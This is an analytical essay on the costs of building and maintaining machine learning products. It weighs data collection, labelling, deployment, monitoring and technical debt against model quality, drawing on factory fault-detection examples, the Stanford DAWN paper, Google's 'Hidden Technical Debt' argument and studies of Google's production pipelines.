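# Why machine learning products are expensive to build and run: data, labelling, deployment and monitoring compared with model quality

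## What a machine learning product consists of, and the claim about its cost

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as "scratched" or "undamaged". A machine learning product is the model plus everything needed to build it, supply it with data, connect it to the rest of a business and keep it working. Examples include voice assistants, fraud checks and driver-assistance systems. These products tend to be expensive, and the reason is not obvious.

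In *Infrastructure for Usable Machine Learning* (2017), the Stanford computer scientists Peter Bailis, Kunle Olukotun, Christopher Ré and Matei Zaharia argued that the expense of machine learning products comes from the work around the model, because engineers lack good tools for it. A system that flags faulty parts on a factory line is a useful example, since it involves nearly all of that work.

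### A fault detector from first picture to retraining

Collecting usable images for a fault detector is an engineering job in itself. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (Erkinov, 2026) gives the example of a carpet four metres wide. Detecting a flaw half a millimetre across takes about three pixels, so covering the carpet's width takes 24,000 pixels and three cameras side by side. The cameras need two kinds of lighting, because stains show best in diffuse light and broken threads in low-angle light. Engineers then clean the data by discarding blurred and duplicate images and matching each image to the right part.

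Examples of faults are also scarce. A carpet mill makes plenty of sound carpet, but some kinds of fault appear only a handful of times a month. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a dataset from a Bosch production line with 1,183,747 examples, of which 0.6%, or roughly 7,100, are anomalous. A program that passed every part would be 99.4% accurate. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) had 50 real pictures of printing defects on Philips electric shavers from which to generate more: 10 of fingerprints, 30 of interrupted print and 10 of smudges. They used an image generator to make 500 artificial pictures of each kind. Their best classifier then sorted 20 of 24 real test pictures correctly, but this result is preliminary because the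 test was so small that one picture changes the score by four points.

Someone has to label the pictures to show which contain faults. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, and it is used to train a model or check it. In Erkinov's design, software picks out patches of carpet that look unusual, and an inspector confirms or rejects each one and assigns it to one of seven families of fault. This should spare the inspector from checking the whole roll, though Erkinov doesn't report inspection hours from a running mill. Labellers also disagree. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose company sells inspection software, describes a steel plant where two people labelled defects inconsistently. Ng says that once they agreed on a method, the plant solved in two days a problem that had been open for many months. He has a commercial interest in the story, but it is plausible because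 contradictory examples make a rule harder to learn.

Training is the step in which an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. Engineers hold back some labelled examples to test the model, because a model can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. Few teams train a model from scratch. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on shaver images, which is called fine-tuning. Training can cost less than labelling. Ratner, Alistarh and colleagues (2019), in *MLSys*, wrote that the original default way of training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, took 13 days and $2,300 of computing. They put the cost of labelling very large training sets at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, but gave no source for that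 range.

A trained fault detector usually outputs a score, and someone must choose the score at which the line rejects a part. Lowering that threshold catches more faults but also wastes more good parts. Which mistake is worse depends on what happens to the parts next. If a worker inspects them again, missed faults can still be caught, so false alarms become the bigger worry. If they go straight to customers, misses matter more. In food inspection, for example, missing dangerous bacteria can put someone in hospital.

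Deployment means putting the model to work on live data, as part of a production system whose outputs people or other software act on. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, describe a deployment at a Turkish factory that makes kitchen hoods, where a robot arm carries a camera over each hood. Overhead lamps caused glare on the metal and glass, so the engineers added lamps, moved them, fitted an anti-glare lens and collected new training images under the new light. The arm could not reach some surfaces, so they moved the camera platform. Two robots published messages under the same names, and neither worked reliably until the engineers separated their messages.

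The finished detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the backlit icons on the control panel resembled surface defects. Ünal and colleagues judged this acceptable for a pilot because an operator checks every flagged spot, which works as long as most errors are false alarms. The time to check one hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station went from three operators to one.

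Monitoring means checking a deployed system's inputs and outputs for signs that it is getting worse. Ordinary software often stops or reports an error when it breaks. A neural network produces an output for almost any picture, so its accuracy can fall silently, as Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues warn in *Trimming the Risk* (2024). This has many chances to happen, because the training set for an inspection model may amount to a fraction of a percent of the images the model will process in its lifetime, according to *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022). The incoming data, or their relation to the right answer, can also change over time, which engineers call drift. Bailis and colleagues blamed drift for the failure of Google Flu Trends, which badly missed the 2013 influenza peak. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor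 Materials Manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where measurements shifted with a new supplier even though the material was supposedly equivalent.

The usual fix is retraining, which requires new data and new labels. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) point out in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* that quality engineers see the errors every day but cannot retrain the model, while the people who can are rarely on the factory floor. In regulated plants, they write, a correction can take weeks to months. One shortcut is to let the model label the new pictures itself, but then it learns from its own mistakes. Abbassi and colleagues built a filter to catch the wrong labels and tested it on prints on popsicle sticks and on glass bottles. Fewer than 9% of the wrong labels got through, and performance on production data rose by up to 14%. Engineers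 automate as many of these steps as they can and call the resulting chain, from raw data through training and checks to a model in use, a pipeline.

### What the Stanford group claimed

Bailis and colleagues wrote their paper to announce DAWN (Data Analytics for What's Next), a five-year project to build machine learning tools. They argued that machine learning was too expensive for all but the best-funded engineering organisations. The others lacked tools for the whole job, from preparing and labelling data to deploying and monitoring the product, rather than better statistical models, because algorithms were "almost always 'good enough' for many important applications". With such tools, they argued, a medical laboratory or a business group could build its own production system without a team of PhDs.

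They attributed most of the effort to three areas. Data preparation meant acquiring, producing and cleaning training data. Feature selection and extraction meant deciding which characteristics of the data matter, such as the width of a weld or the colour of a thread. They used "productionization" to mean deploying, monitoring and debugging a robust product.

They supported this with examples and an analogy. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot had all needed large and costly teams. They wrote that most people on teams like Siri's did not work on training models, but gave no headcount. They used medical images to make the case for labelling. An algorithm can recognise dogs as well as a person does because the internet holds millions of labelled dog pictures, but it will not do as well on cancer scans until experts have spent years labelling them.

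The analogy was with databases and search engines. Before relational databases arrived in the 1970s, programmers wrote low-level code to arrange data on the disk. Databases hid that work behind a simple interface, and organisations that had run one or two custom applications came to run thousands. Search also became simpler, and any developer can now add it to a program by linking a free library. These are good precedents for what tools can do, but they fit a fault detector only loosely, because people at each plant have to decide what counts as a scratch, while the exact answer to a database query follows from the stored data.

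Bailis and colleagues did not measure how effort divides among the parts of a machine learning product. The numbers in their paper cover the speed of their own software and the price of hardware, such as a $1,200 graphics card needed to process images from a 50-cent sensor. For the division of effort, they cited a 2014 workshop paper on maintenance costs by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, and otherwise relied on their own considerable experience.

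What counted as modelling also varied. *DAWN*, a slide deck on the project by the same four, listed model tuning among the things that take huge effort. Zaharia (2018), in a talk that reused the title *Infrastructure for Usable Machine Learning*, said that most effort went into data preparation, quality assurance, debugging and productionization, "not modeling!" He presented no data for this either, and the talk introduced MLflow, a tool from Databricks, where he also worked. Many others agreed. Ratner and several dozen colleagues, including all four Stanford authors, wrote in 2019 that running a strong model on a packaged dataset had never been easier and that the surrounding systems were increasingly the bottleneck.

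The 2017 paper proposed measuring success by the time and cost of specifying and running an application, together with the benefit to its user. The project's closing page, Stanford DAWN's *A Five-Year Research Project to Democratize AI*, credits the work with new tools and companies but gives no figure for time or money saved.

### Three claims in one

The Stanford argument joins three statements that can be true or false separately:

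- (a) Most of the effort in a machine learning product goes into work other than modelling.
- (b) That work is expensive because good tools for it are missing.
- (c) Better tools would cut the cost more than better models would.

Good time sheets could settle (a) but not (b), because work can take a long time for reasons that no tool removes. The engineers at the hood factory had to move lamps and a camera platform by hand. Software cannot make rare faults more common at the mill, although synthetic images may help. In a regulated plant, part of the delay in correcting a model comes from escalation and revalidation. Ng's steel plant is a mixed case, since a tool exposed the disagreement between the labellers but two people had to agree to resolve it.

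(c) does not follow from (a), because a better model could also reduce the costs outside modelling. If modelling is a fifth of the total cost, better models are limited to saving a fifth only if they leave the other costs unchanged. Let *M* be the cost of modelling and *R* the cost of everything else. Better tools reduce *R* by a share *t*, while better models reduce *M* by a share *m* and perhaps also *R* by a share *s*. Then (a) means that *R* > *M*, while (c) means that *tR* > *mM* + *sR*. Suppose *M* is 20 and *R* is 80. Tools that save a quarter of *R* save 20. A model that only halves the cost of modelling saves 10, but one that also removes a fifth of the other costs saves 26, which is more than the tools save.

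Better models do remove some of the other work. The Stanford group attributed most of the effort to three areas, one of which was feature extraction. Ünal and colleagues note that in surface inspection, features learned by neural networks have largely replaced hand-made ones. The shaver system includes a detector that trains only on defect-free pictures, so that detector needs no labelled defects.

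Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Ré, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, reported in *How Foundation Models Changed our Work* (2022) that they had achieved the best results yet on data cleaning and integration without being trained for those tasks. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Systems for Foundation Models, and Foundation Models for Systems*, he wrote that they had "radically improved" data systems he had been trying to build for a decade.

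Ré (2023), in *First-Mile vs. Last-Mile AI Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*, argued that going from 85% to 99% correct means cutting errors by a factor of 15, and that closing such gaps would still take work on a company's own data. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than the early 2023 models he was writing about, so the size of the gap he described is out of date, though the arithmetic still holds.

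Evidence that data work beats model work does not establish (c) either. *Enhancing the Performance of Computer Vision Systems in Industry* (Nieberl, Zeiser and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on public pictures of metal castings and leather. Tuning the settings of a small neural network gave 83% accuracy on castings and 53% on leather. With the settings then kept fixed, removing 39 mislabelled casting pictures and adding altered copies and artificial images to both sets brought accuracy to 93% and 62%. The tests used only 123 and 60 pictures, and the tuned leather model had passed every part as good, so its 53% was just the share of good parts.

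More importantly, tuning a small network is a weak test of what a better model could achieve. Nieberl and colleagues cite a team that reached 99.72% on the casting dataset with large pre-trained networks, though perhaps not on the same test pictures. They also acknowledge that the data work took substantial manual labour, including having an expert select from the artificial images, but they did not count the hours.

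## Why upkeep should cost more than model building: the theoretical argument

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that teams can develop and deploy machine learning systems quickly and cheaply, but that maintaining them is difficult and expensive. This was a longer version of the team's workshop paper from a year earlier, which the Stanford group cited. It became the standard statement of the case that machine learning products cost more to maintain than to build.

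Sculley and colleagues framed this as technical debt, the future maintenance cost that engineers take on by building something quickly. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. Taking on such debt can be sensible, but it grows if nobody pays it down through work such as deleting dead code and adding tests. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems carry all the debt of ordinary software plus some of their own. The extra debt is hard to see by reading any one piece of code because it lies in the connections between parts of a system. They wrote from experience and measured nothing, so their argument depends on whether the mechanisms they described are real and how much each one costs.

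### How learning ties the parts together

Software engineers keep maintenance cheap by isolating the parts of a program, so that a change to one leaves the rest alone. This is hard to do in a machine learning model because training mixes all its inputs together. Suppose a model predicts carpet faults from loom speed and humidity, and an engineer adds a temperature reading. Temperature and humidity tend to move together, so training shifts some weight from humidity to temperature, and the score of almost every roll of carpet changes. A rejection threshold chosen for the old scores may now be wrong. Sculley and colleagues called this problem entanglement and summarised it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Changes to training settings or the selection of data can cause it too.

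Because of entanglement, improving one model can make the whole system worse. Suppose three fault detectors vote on ten parts. The first is wrong on parts 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4, 5 and 6, and the third on 7, 8 and 9. No two are wrong on the same part, so the majority is right on all ten. An engineer then retrains the first detector, and it is now wrong only on parts 4 and 5. It makes one fewer mistake, but the second detector is also wrong on those parts, so the majority now gets both wrong.

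*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make the models that depend on it perform worse, using a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and others used those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A different training method cut the depth model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But when Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors on the new estimates, two car detectors' scores fell, one from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100 and the other from 33.6 to 32.8. The new depth model was more accurate at close range but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were.

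These losses are small, and because the experiment was designed to study the effect, it can't be used to estimate how often such cases arise. A large enough improvement in one model can also outweigh the damage from entanglement, as when the first car detector scored 68.1 with the true depths in place of estimates.

A correction cascade is a form of entanglement that engineers build deliberately to save time. Suppose a mill's model for detecting faults in plain carpet scores patterned carpet 0.2 too high. An engineer trains a small second model to subtract 0.2, and later a third to adjust the second for wool. If someone then fixes the first model's scores for patterned carpet, the second model still subtracts 0.2, and the system misses faults. Sculley and colleagues called this an improvement deadlock, because improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They advised teaching a single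 model to distinguish the cases, or training a separate one.

The people who maintain a model may not know who relies on it. For example, the purchasing department might start rating yarn suppliers by the fault scores in a log. If the model is retrained and gives slightly higher scores, every supplier will look worse, and the model's team won't know until someone complains. Sculley and colleagues called such users undeclared consumers.

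Models also depend on signals that other teams produce and can change at any time. If a sensor reads two degrees too high, a model trained on its readings learns to allow for the error. If another team then recalibrates the sensor without notice, the predictions go wrong. Engineers can protect the model by freezing a copy of the signal, but the copy goes stale and someone has to maintain both versions.

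Other inputs add little to a model but can still break it. In one example from the Google paper, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers in the model to ease the transition. A year later, a programmer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it still used for some older products. Engineers can find these inputs by removing each one in turn and retesting the model, but this is slow when there are hundreds of inputs.

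A model in use can influence its own future training data. If inspectors look only at the parts that a fault detector flags, the faults it misses are never labelled, and the next version learns that such parts are sound. Having inspectors also check some unflagged parts at random breaks this direct feedback loop, but takes more of their time. Hidden feedback loops run through the outside world and are harder to notice. On a shopping page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews, better product choices change which reviews people click on, and those clicks become training data for the review system.

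### The code around the model

Glue code gets data into and out of a ready-made package. Over time it takes on the quirks of that package, so trying a rival package means rewriting the glue. A pipeline jungle forms when data preparation grows one source at a time. One script collects data, another joins tables, a third takes a sample, and files pile up in between. Testing the jungle often requires an expensive run of the whole pipeline.

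Configuration means the settings that determine which data and inputs a model uses and how it trains. Sculley and colleagues wrote that in a mature system these settings can have far more lines than the ordinary code, and that people often treat checking them as unimportant. In one of their examples, a system logged an input wrongly from 14 to 17 September. Someone has to write that exception into the settings, and everyone who later trains on that month's data has to know about it.

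"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also warns about abandoned experiments left in live code. It cites Knight Capital, whose trading system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code. That kind of failure doesn't depend on machine learning. Ordinary software also has glue code and bad settings, although machine learning projects may have more of both.

### Why isolating the parts does not remove the cost

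Programmers usually control costs like these by putting a component behind a fixed interface, testing it against a specification, and letting a compiler list everything that depends on it. Some of these remedies also work for machine learning. Access controls expose undeclared consumers, a common interface makes glue code reusable, and code review catches bad settings. Sculley and colleagues also described a system in which engineers annotate each data source so that automated checks can trace what uses it.

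The remedies fail against entanglement because people use machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't specify the right behaviour without data. A programmer can safely replace one sorting routine with a faster one, because both must return the same list. But two fault detectors can accept the same pictures and return the same kind of score yet make different mistakes, so replacing one can cause problems for whatever has adapted to its mistakes. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examined an image-captioning system in which it was hard even to assign blame for an error. The object recogniser wrongly listed a computer. The sentence generator then gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

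Molino and Ré (2021), in *Declarative Machine Learning Systems*, contrasted machine learning projects with databases. A change in how a database stores its data doesn't affect the programs that query it, whereas in machine learning projects a change in the size or distribution of the data ends up changing the code. This weakens the database analogy in the 2017 paper that Ré co-wrote. Molino and Ré were still optimistic, and proposed that users declare only the task and the format of their data and let software build the rest. That would remove a lot of glue code and many small decisions, but it probably wouldn't reduce entanglement, since the resulting model would still learn from data that change.

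The debt argument therefore only partly supports the Stanford claim that work around the model is expensive because tools are missing. Better tools could plausibly fix problems with glue code, pipeline jungles, configuration and undeclared consumers. Entanglement and feedback loops come from learning itself, so tools can help engineers notice them but can't eliminate them.

### The 5% and the 95%

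The best-known number in this literature comes from Sculley and colleagues, who suggested that glue code could make up 95% or more of a mature system, leaving 5% or less for machine learning itself. They were arguing that writing one's own model code may be cheaper than wrapping somebody else's package. The figure is an estimate from experience, since they named no system and counted no lines. The paper's famous diagram shows a small black box for machine learning code surrounded by much bigger boxes, but the sizes of the boxes aren't based on measurements.

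*A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) counted the machine learning code in 2,928 open-source Python projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 user stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. On average, 42% of the files and 34% of the functions involved machine learning. In a hand-checked sample, the shares were lowest, at 31% and 24%, for systems that used machine learning to do something for end users. Most of the code was ordinary, as Sculley and colleagues had claimed, but their figure of 5% for machine learning code looks extreme.

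The comparison is loose, though, because Sens and colleagues used a broad definition, counting every function that calls a machine learning library, and most of the projects they studied were libraries. A company's internal system, with live data feeds and years of accumulated patches, may well be closer to the Google figure.

Even an exact count of the code would be a poor measure of cost. Labelling a hundred thousand pictures may take years of work but adds no code, while a package that someone else maintains adds a lot of code and may cost very little. Coding agents, in which a language model writes and edits software over many steps, are an extreme case. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven for *Harness Engineering* (2026). The smallest has a core of about 100 lines and the largest has about 1.1 million lines, yet the smallest scored in the same range on benchmarks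 as systems a thousand times its size. Most of the code in the large ones was for safety, the user interface and extensions.

### From the largest share to the bottleneck

Suppose a proper measurement of effort found that modelling takes 10%, data preparation 50%, and everything else, including deployment and monitoring, 40%. These invented numbers are in the spirit of the Stanford claim. If a stage takes a share *p* of the effort and some advance divides that stage's effort by *k*, total effort falls by a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*k*). By this calculation, even eliminating modelling would save only 10%, while halving data preparation would save 25%, so it is natural to call data preparation the bottleneck.

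This calculation holds only if the stages are independent, and entanglement means that they often aren't. The Google paper that people cite for the shares makes an argument that undermines the calculation. The table shows how much the independence assumption matters, with the original effort set at 100.

| Change | Modelling | Data preparation | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
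| Modelling becomes free | 0 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| A tool halves data preparation | 10 | 25 | 40 | 75 |
| The same tool, but its rougher data add half to everything else | 10 | 25 | 60 | 95 |
| A better model halves modelling and needs 60% less data preparation | 5 | 20 | 40 | 65 |

A model that halves the modelling work matches the data tool if it also removes 40% of data preparation, and foundation models make that plausible for some tasks.

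The largest stage isn't always the easiest to cut, and the stage that takes the most work isn't always the one that causes the most delay. Fifty labellers working in parallel may finish in a week, while an approval that takes someone an hour can hold up a product for a month. A cost comparison also leaves out what the product is worth. If a fault detector is too inaccurate to use, a better model might make it usable, but cheaper data preparation won't unless the savings go into better data.

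### Attempts to measure the debt

Sculley and colleagues conceded that technical debt has no strict metric. Researchers have since counted the code comments in which programmers admit to it, such as "TODO: fix this properly". An early comparison of 318 machine learning projects with 318 ordinary ones found that the share of comments admitting debt was about twice as high in the machine learning projects. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the comparison with 159 projects of each kind and added 159 built around large language models. Programmers admitted debt in 4.10% of comments in the machine learning projects, 3.95% in the language model projects and 3.23% in ordinary software. The ratio between machine learning and ordinary software had fallen from about 2 to 1.27, which Selvanayagam and colleagues attributed to maturing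 tools and practices.

These figures are rough. Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the flagged comments from language model projects and found that 166 were false alarms, so a modest difference in false alarms between the groups could account for much of the gap. Admitted debt also lasted longer in ordinary software, with a median of 776 days compared with 401 in machine learning projects, which counts against the idea that learned systems are unusually hard to clean up. But comments record only the problems programmers know about, and the Google argument was mostly about problems that go unnoticed.

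Studies disagree about which stage holds the most technical debt. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Ximenes, Alves and colleagues, 2025) used a focus group to rate 30 causes of debt in machine learning code. The group judged 24 highly relevant, 14 of them in data pre-processing. In the language model projects that Selvanayagam and colleagues studied, deployment and monitoring held 30% of the debt that developers admitted to, the initial training of models 23% and data preparation only 10%. Both findings could be right, since a team that uses a ready-made model has less data to prepare. Neither study measured the cost of the debt.

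### Debt in products built on language models

A product that calls a company's language model over the internet depends on a model that the provider changes and eventually switches off, so its developers cannot keep using a frozen copy indefinitely. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Human readers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to something broken. Late changes were less common when the warning was longer. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service, only about one change in seven came late.

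The size of the fix depended on how much the team had built on the old model. Products that only sent it written instructions, or prompts, needed a median of six added lines, while products that had fine-tuned it needed 693 because their tuning did not carry over to the replacement. The standard software remedy, routing calls through a layer that isolates a product from its choice of model, did little for timing. Teams that already had such a layer made 70% of their changes late, against 72% for teams without one.

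Entanglement also affects these products. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three upgrades among OpenAI's models between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. Some upgrades raised the overall score by as much as 7.3 percentage points, yet up to 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse answers. An upgrade like that would make a product worse if it depended on those questions. Such regressions may be becoming less common, however. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of language models that judge search results, reports that regressions grew rarer as the underlying model matured and that their frequency depended heavily on the prompt.

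A good set of tests seems to make switching models faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a structured process built around a test set. The engineers had also learned from the first attempt, so not all of the saving came from the tests, but it is the sort of saving that the Stanford group expected from tools.

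Prompts have become a source of technical debt. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) examined debt that developers admitted in comments, across 93,142 Python files that use language model services. Prompts accounted for 6.6% of the comments sampled, more than any other cause specific to language models. All such causes together accounted for about 18%, so most of the admitted debt was of older kinds. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most prompt debt never reaches a comment because prompts look self-explanatory. An instruction such as "do not apologize" can stay in a prompt for years after everyone has forgotten its purpose.

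Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, add more places for debt to build up. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) maps 31 known kinds of AI debt onto agent systems but does not measure what any of them costs. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) separates this debt from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of running a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Even if a team removed all its debt by tidying its prompts, tools and tests, some of the tax would remain. Better modelling might reduce this upkeep cost further by making the model more predictable.

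## Records of deployed systems: where computing goes and what breaks

The argument that upkeep costs more than model building came from engineers' experience. Companies keep records that can be used to test parts of it, such as automatic logs of the computing they use and engineers' reports on outages.

### From a trained model to live predictions

A trained model is a file of numbers that runs only with the right versions of other software. Engineers therefore usually start deployment by bundling the model with that software and the code that prepares its inputs. This bundle, called a container, behaves the same way on any suitable machine. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how Microsoft runs containers for language models on clusters of graphics processors. A gateway receives each request, and a load balancer sends it to a machine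 that has answered its recent health checks and has spare capacity. On that machine, a program called the inference engine runs the model to compute the answer.

A model's answer has to arrive in time. If carpet moves past a camera at half a metre a second and each picture covers half a metre, the detector has one second per picture. A more accurate model that needs two seconds is no use unless the mill buys a second machine to share the work. In systems with many users, graphics processors are most efficient when they handle requests in batches, but the first request in a batch has to wait for the others. In the Microsoft system, half of all requests got a complete answer within 0.28 seconds in June 2025, and three-quarters within 0.91 seconds.

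Before a new model replaces the old one, it should pass validation gates, which are automatic tests that can block a release. One gate checks the data for problems such as a missing column or a sudden fall in the number of rows. Another tests the model on held-back examples and compares it with the model already in use. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, a talk on running machine learning systems at Google, counted failures that an accuracy test would miss, such as a model that doesn't load in the live system or runs much more slowly there.

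Engineers then release the model in stages. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, advised running new software and settings first in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that no user depends on. The team can then send the new model a small share of live requests, perhaps one in a hundred, and compare its results with the old model's before increasing the share. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back to the previous version. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) relied on rollbacks, on-call rotas and hand-written rules that block wrong outputs. Rollback is quick only if everything around the model still works with the old version. If another team has meanwhile retrained its own model on the new model's outputs, rolling back will disrupt that team's model.

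Some faults get past the checks on a model because the checks use the wrong data. One is training-serving skew, where the system itself causes a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It often arises because separate programs prepare the data for training and for live use. The first processes months of history, while the second has to prepare a single input almost instantly, so different engineers may write them in different ways.

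Suppose a mill's humidity sensor sometimes drops out. The training program fills each gap with the average humidity, 55%, but the live program fills it with zero. The training data contains no humidity of zero, so the model's fault scores go wrong whenever the sensor drops out. Nothing crashes, and the model passes the validation gate because the training program also prepared the test examples. A staged release might reveal the error. Engineers can prevent it by using the same preparation code in both programs, or by saving the inputs that the live program gives the model and training on those.

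Skew is easy to mistake for drift. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, warns that much of what looks like a change in the world on a monitoring dashboard comes from internal mistakes, such as filling in missing values wrongly or using the wrong version of a model. Confusing skew with drift can be expensive, because teams usually respond to drift by retraining, and retraining the humidity model with the same two programs would not fix the fault. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on 15 years of running such services, includes skew among the incidents it analyses.

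### Where the computing goes at Google

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed the logs of 3,000 pipelines at Google over about four months. The pipelines belonged to hundreds of teams, in areas such as advertising, maps and video recommendation, and trained more than 450,000 models. All used TensorFlow Extended (TFX), a Google toolkit for building pipelines that may itself have reduced the cost of this work. TFX records every step a pipeline runs, with its inputs and outputs, and the logs held 7.7 million steps. Xin and colleagues grouped the steps by purpose and added up the computing each group used.

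Training took less than a third of the computing. Analysing and validating the data and models took about 35%, and reading in the data took about 22%. The exact share for training is uncertain. The introduction to the same paper puts it at 20%, and a later breakdown of the computing a run uses up to each stage implies about 24% for pipelines that train each model from scratch. On any of these figures, most of the computing went on something other than training, even though about two-thirds of the training runs used neural networks.

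Better tools could reduce some of this computing. Reading in the data took a lot of it largely because TFX often makes its own copy of each chunk, shuffles it and splits it into training and test sets. Xin and colleagues point out that the copying is unnecessary when the data source can supply a fixed snapshot in random order. Consecutive models in the same pipeline shared about two-thirds of their data chunks on average, so software could reuse much of the preparation. Validation is harder to call waste, because it includes measuring a model's errors separately on many subsets of the data. Only about half of the pipelines had checks that block a bad release.

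These figures fit the Stanford group's claim that most of the effort lies outside modelling, but they measure computing rather than staff time, so they can't show how the payroll is divided. An engineer might spend three weeks working out why two tables don't match, using a query that runs in seconds. Copying a year of data uses a lot of computing but almost no staff time. Labelling by hand barely shows up in a computing log, just as it adds no code.

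Google is also an unusual company. Each of its pipelines trained seven models a day on average, and about 1% of them trained more than a hundred. A factory that retrains its fault detector twice a year runs these steps far less often. Most of the pipelines used no more than 100 columns of input data, and a company training a large language model from scratch would probably use a far larger share of its computing for training. Xin and colleagues expected their findings to apply elsewhere because other companies' toolkits resemble TFX, but companies can use similar tools for very different workloads.

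The logs also leave out teams that gave up before deploying a model, because Xin and colleagues included only pipelines that had deployed at least one. This would understate the cost of modelling if most of those teams gave up because they could not make a model accurate enough, or the cost of data work if most gave up because their data were too messy.

### Models that never went into use

Most of the models these pipelines trained were never deployed. Xin and colleagues write in their introduction that one retraining in four led to a deployed model, though their detailed analysis puts the share closer to one in five. A pipeline may hold back a new model because it is no better than the old one, because it fails a check, or because the system limits how often models can change.

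An undeployed model can still be useful as the starting point for training the next one, so Xin and colleagues excluded pipelines that reused models in this way, along with every step whose output another run might have shared. Even with these exclusions, more than 30% of the computing went to runs that produced no deployed model.

They found no simple reason why some models were not deployed. Changes in the data and code were about as common before deployed models as before undeployed ones. They also ruled out limits on how often models could be released, because a model took 168 hours to train on average, while deployments were only about 40 hours apart. This reasoning is weak, because a pipeline can train several models at once. A pipeline that starts seven models a day will finish seven a day however long each one takes, so a limit of one release a day would still leave six unreleased.

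Xin and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict partway through a run whether it would end in a deployment. Its inputs included the type of model, how far the data and code differed from those of recent runs, and how often each step had run. They trained it on pipelines that held about 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deployed and on undeployed models, so guessing scores 50%. The best simple rule they tried, based on the type of model, scored 60%.

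The predictor gets better as a run proceeds, but there is less computing left to save:

| When the predictor decides | Balanced accuracy | Computing already spent on the run |
|---|---|---|
| After reading in the data | 73.7% | 31% |
| Just before training | 80.1% | 53% |
| After training | 81.8% | 77% |
| After validation | 94.8% | 100% |

Engineers can choose how confident the predictor must be before it stops a run. Xin and colleagues calculated that deciding just before training could avoid half of the wasted computing without stopping any run that would have produced a deployed model. Avoiding more than about 60% of the waste would mean stopping many useful runs as well.

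The estimate of half is probably too generous. As Xin and colleagues describe the calculation, it counts all the computing for each stopped run as saved, although the pipeline has already used 53% of it by the time the predictor decides. Counting only the remainder would bring the saving nearer to a quarter of the waste, or somewhat more if later runs could reuse the early steps. The estimate also comes from logs of past runs, and a live trial might give a different result. Even a quarter of the waste would be a lot of computing at Google's scale, though, and a tool could save it without any improvement in the models.

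### What broke in a large Google pipeline

Outages also add to running costs, because someone has to get the system working again. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed about a decade of outages in one of the largest and oldest machine learning pipelines at Google. Most were not specific to machine learning. They more often happened because the pipeline was a distributed system, meaning that it ran on many computers that had to coordinate.

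The abstract of their talk gives no counts, and two later accounts of the review differ. According to the Stanford lecture notes, the two engineers examined 96 failures, of which 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning and 36 (38%) had causes that were. McGlohon, who also worked at Google, reported that 30% were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The two accounts may have classified the failures differently.

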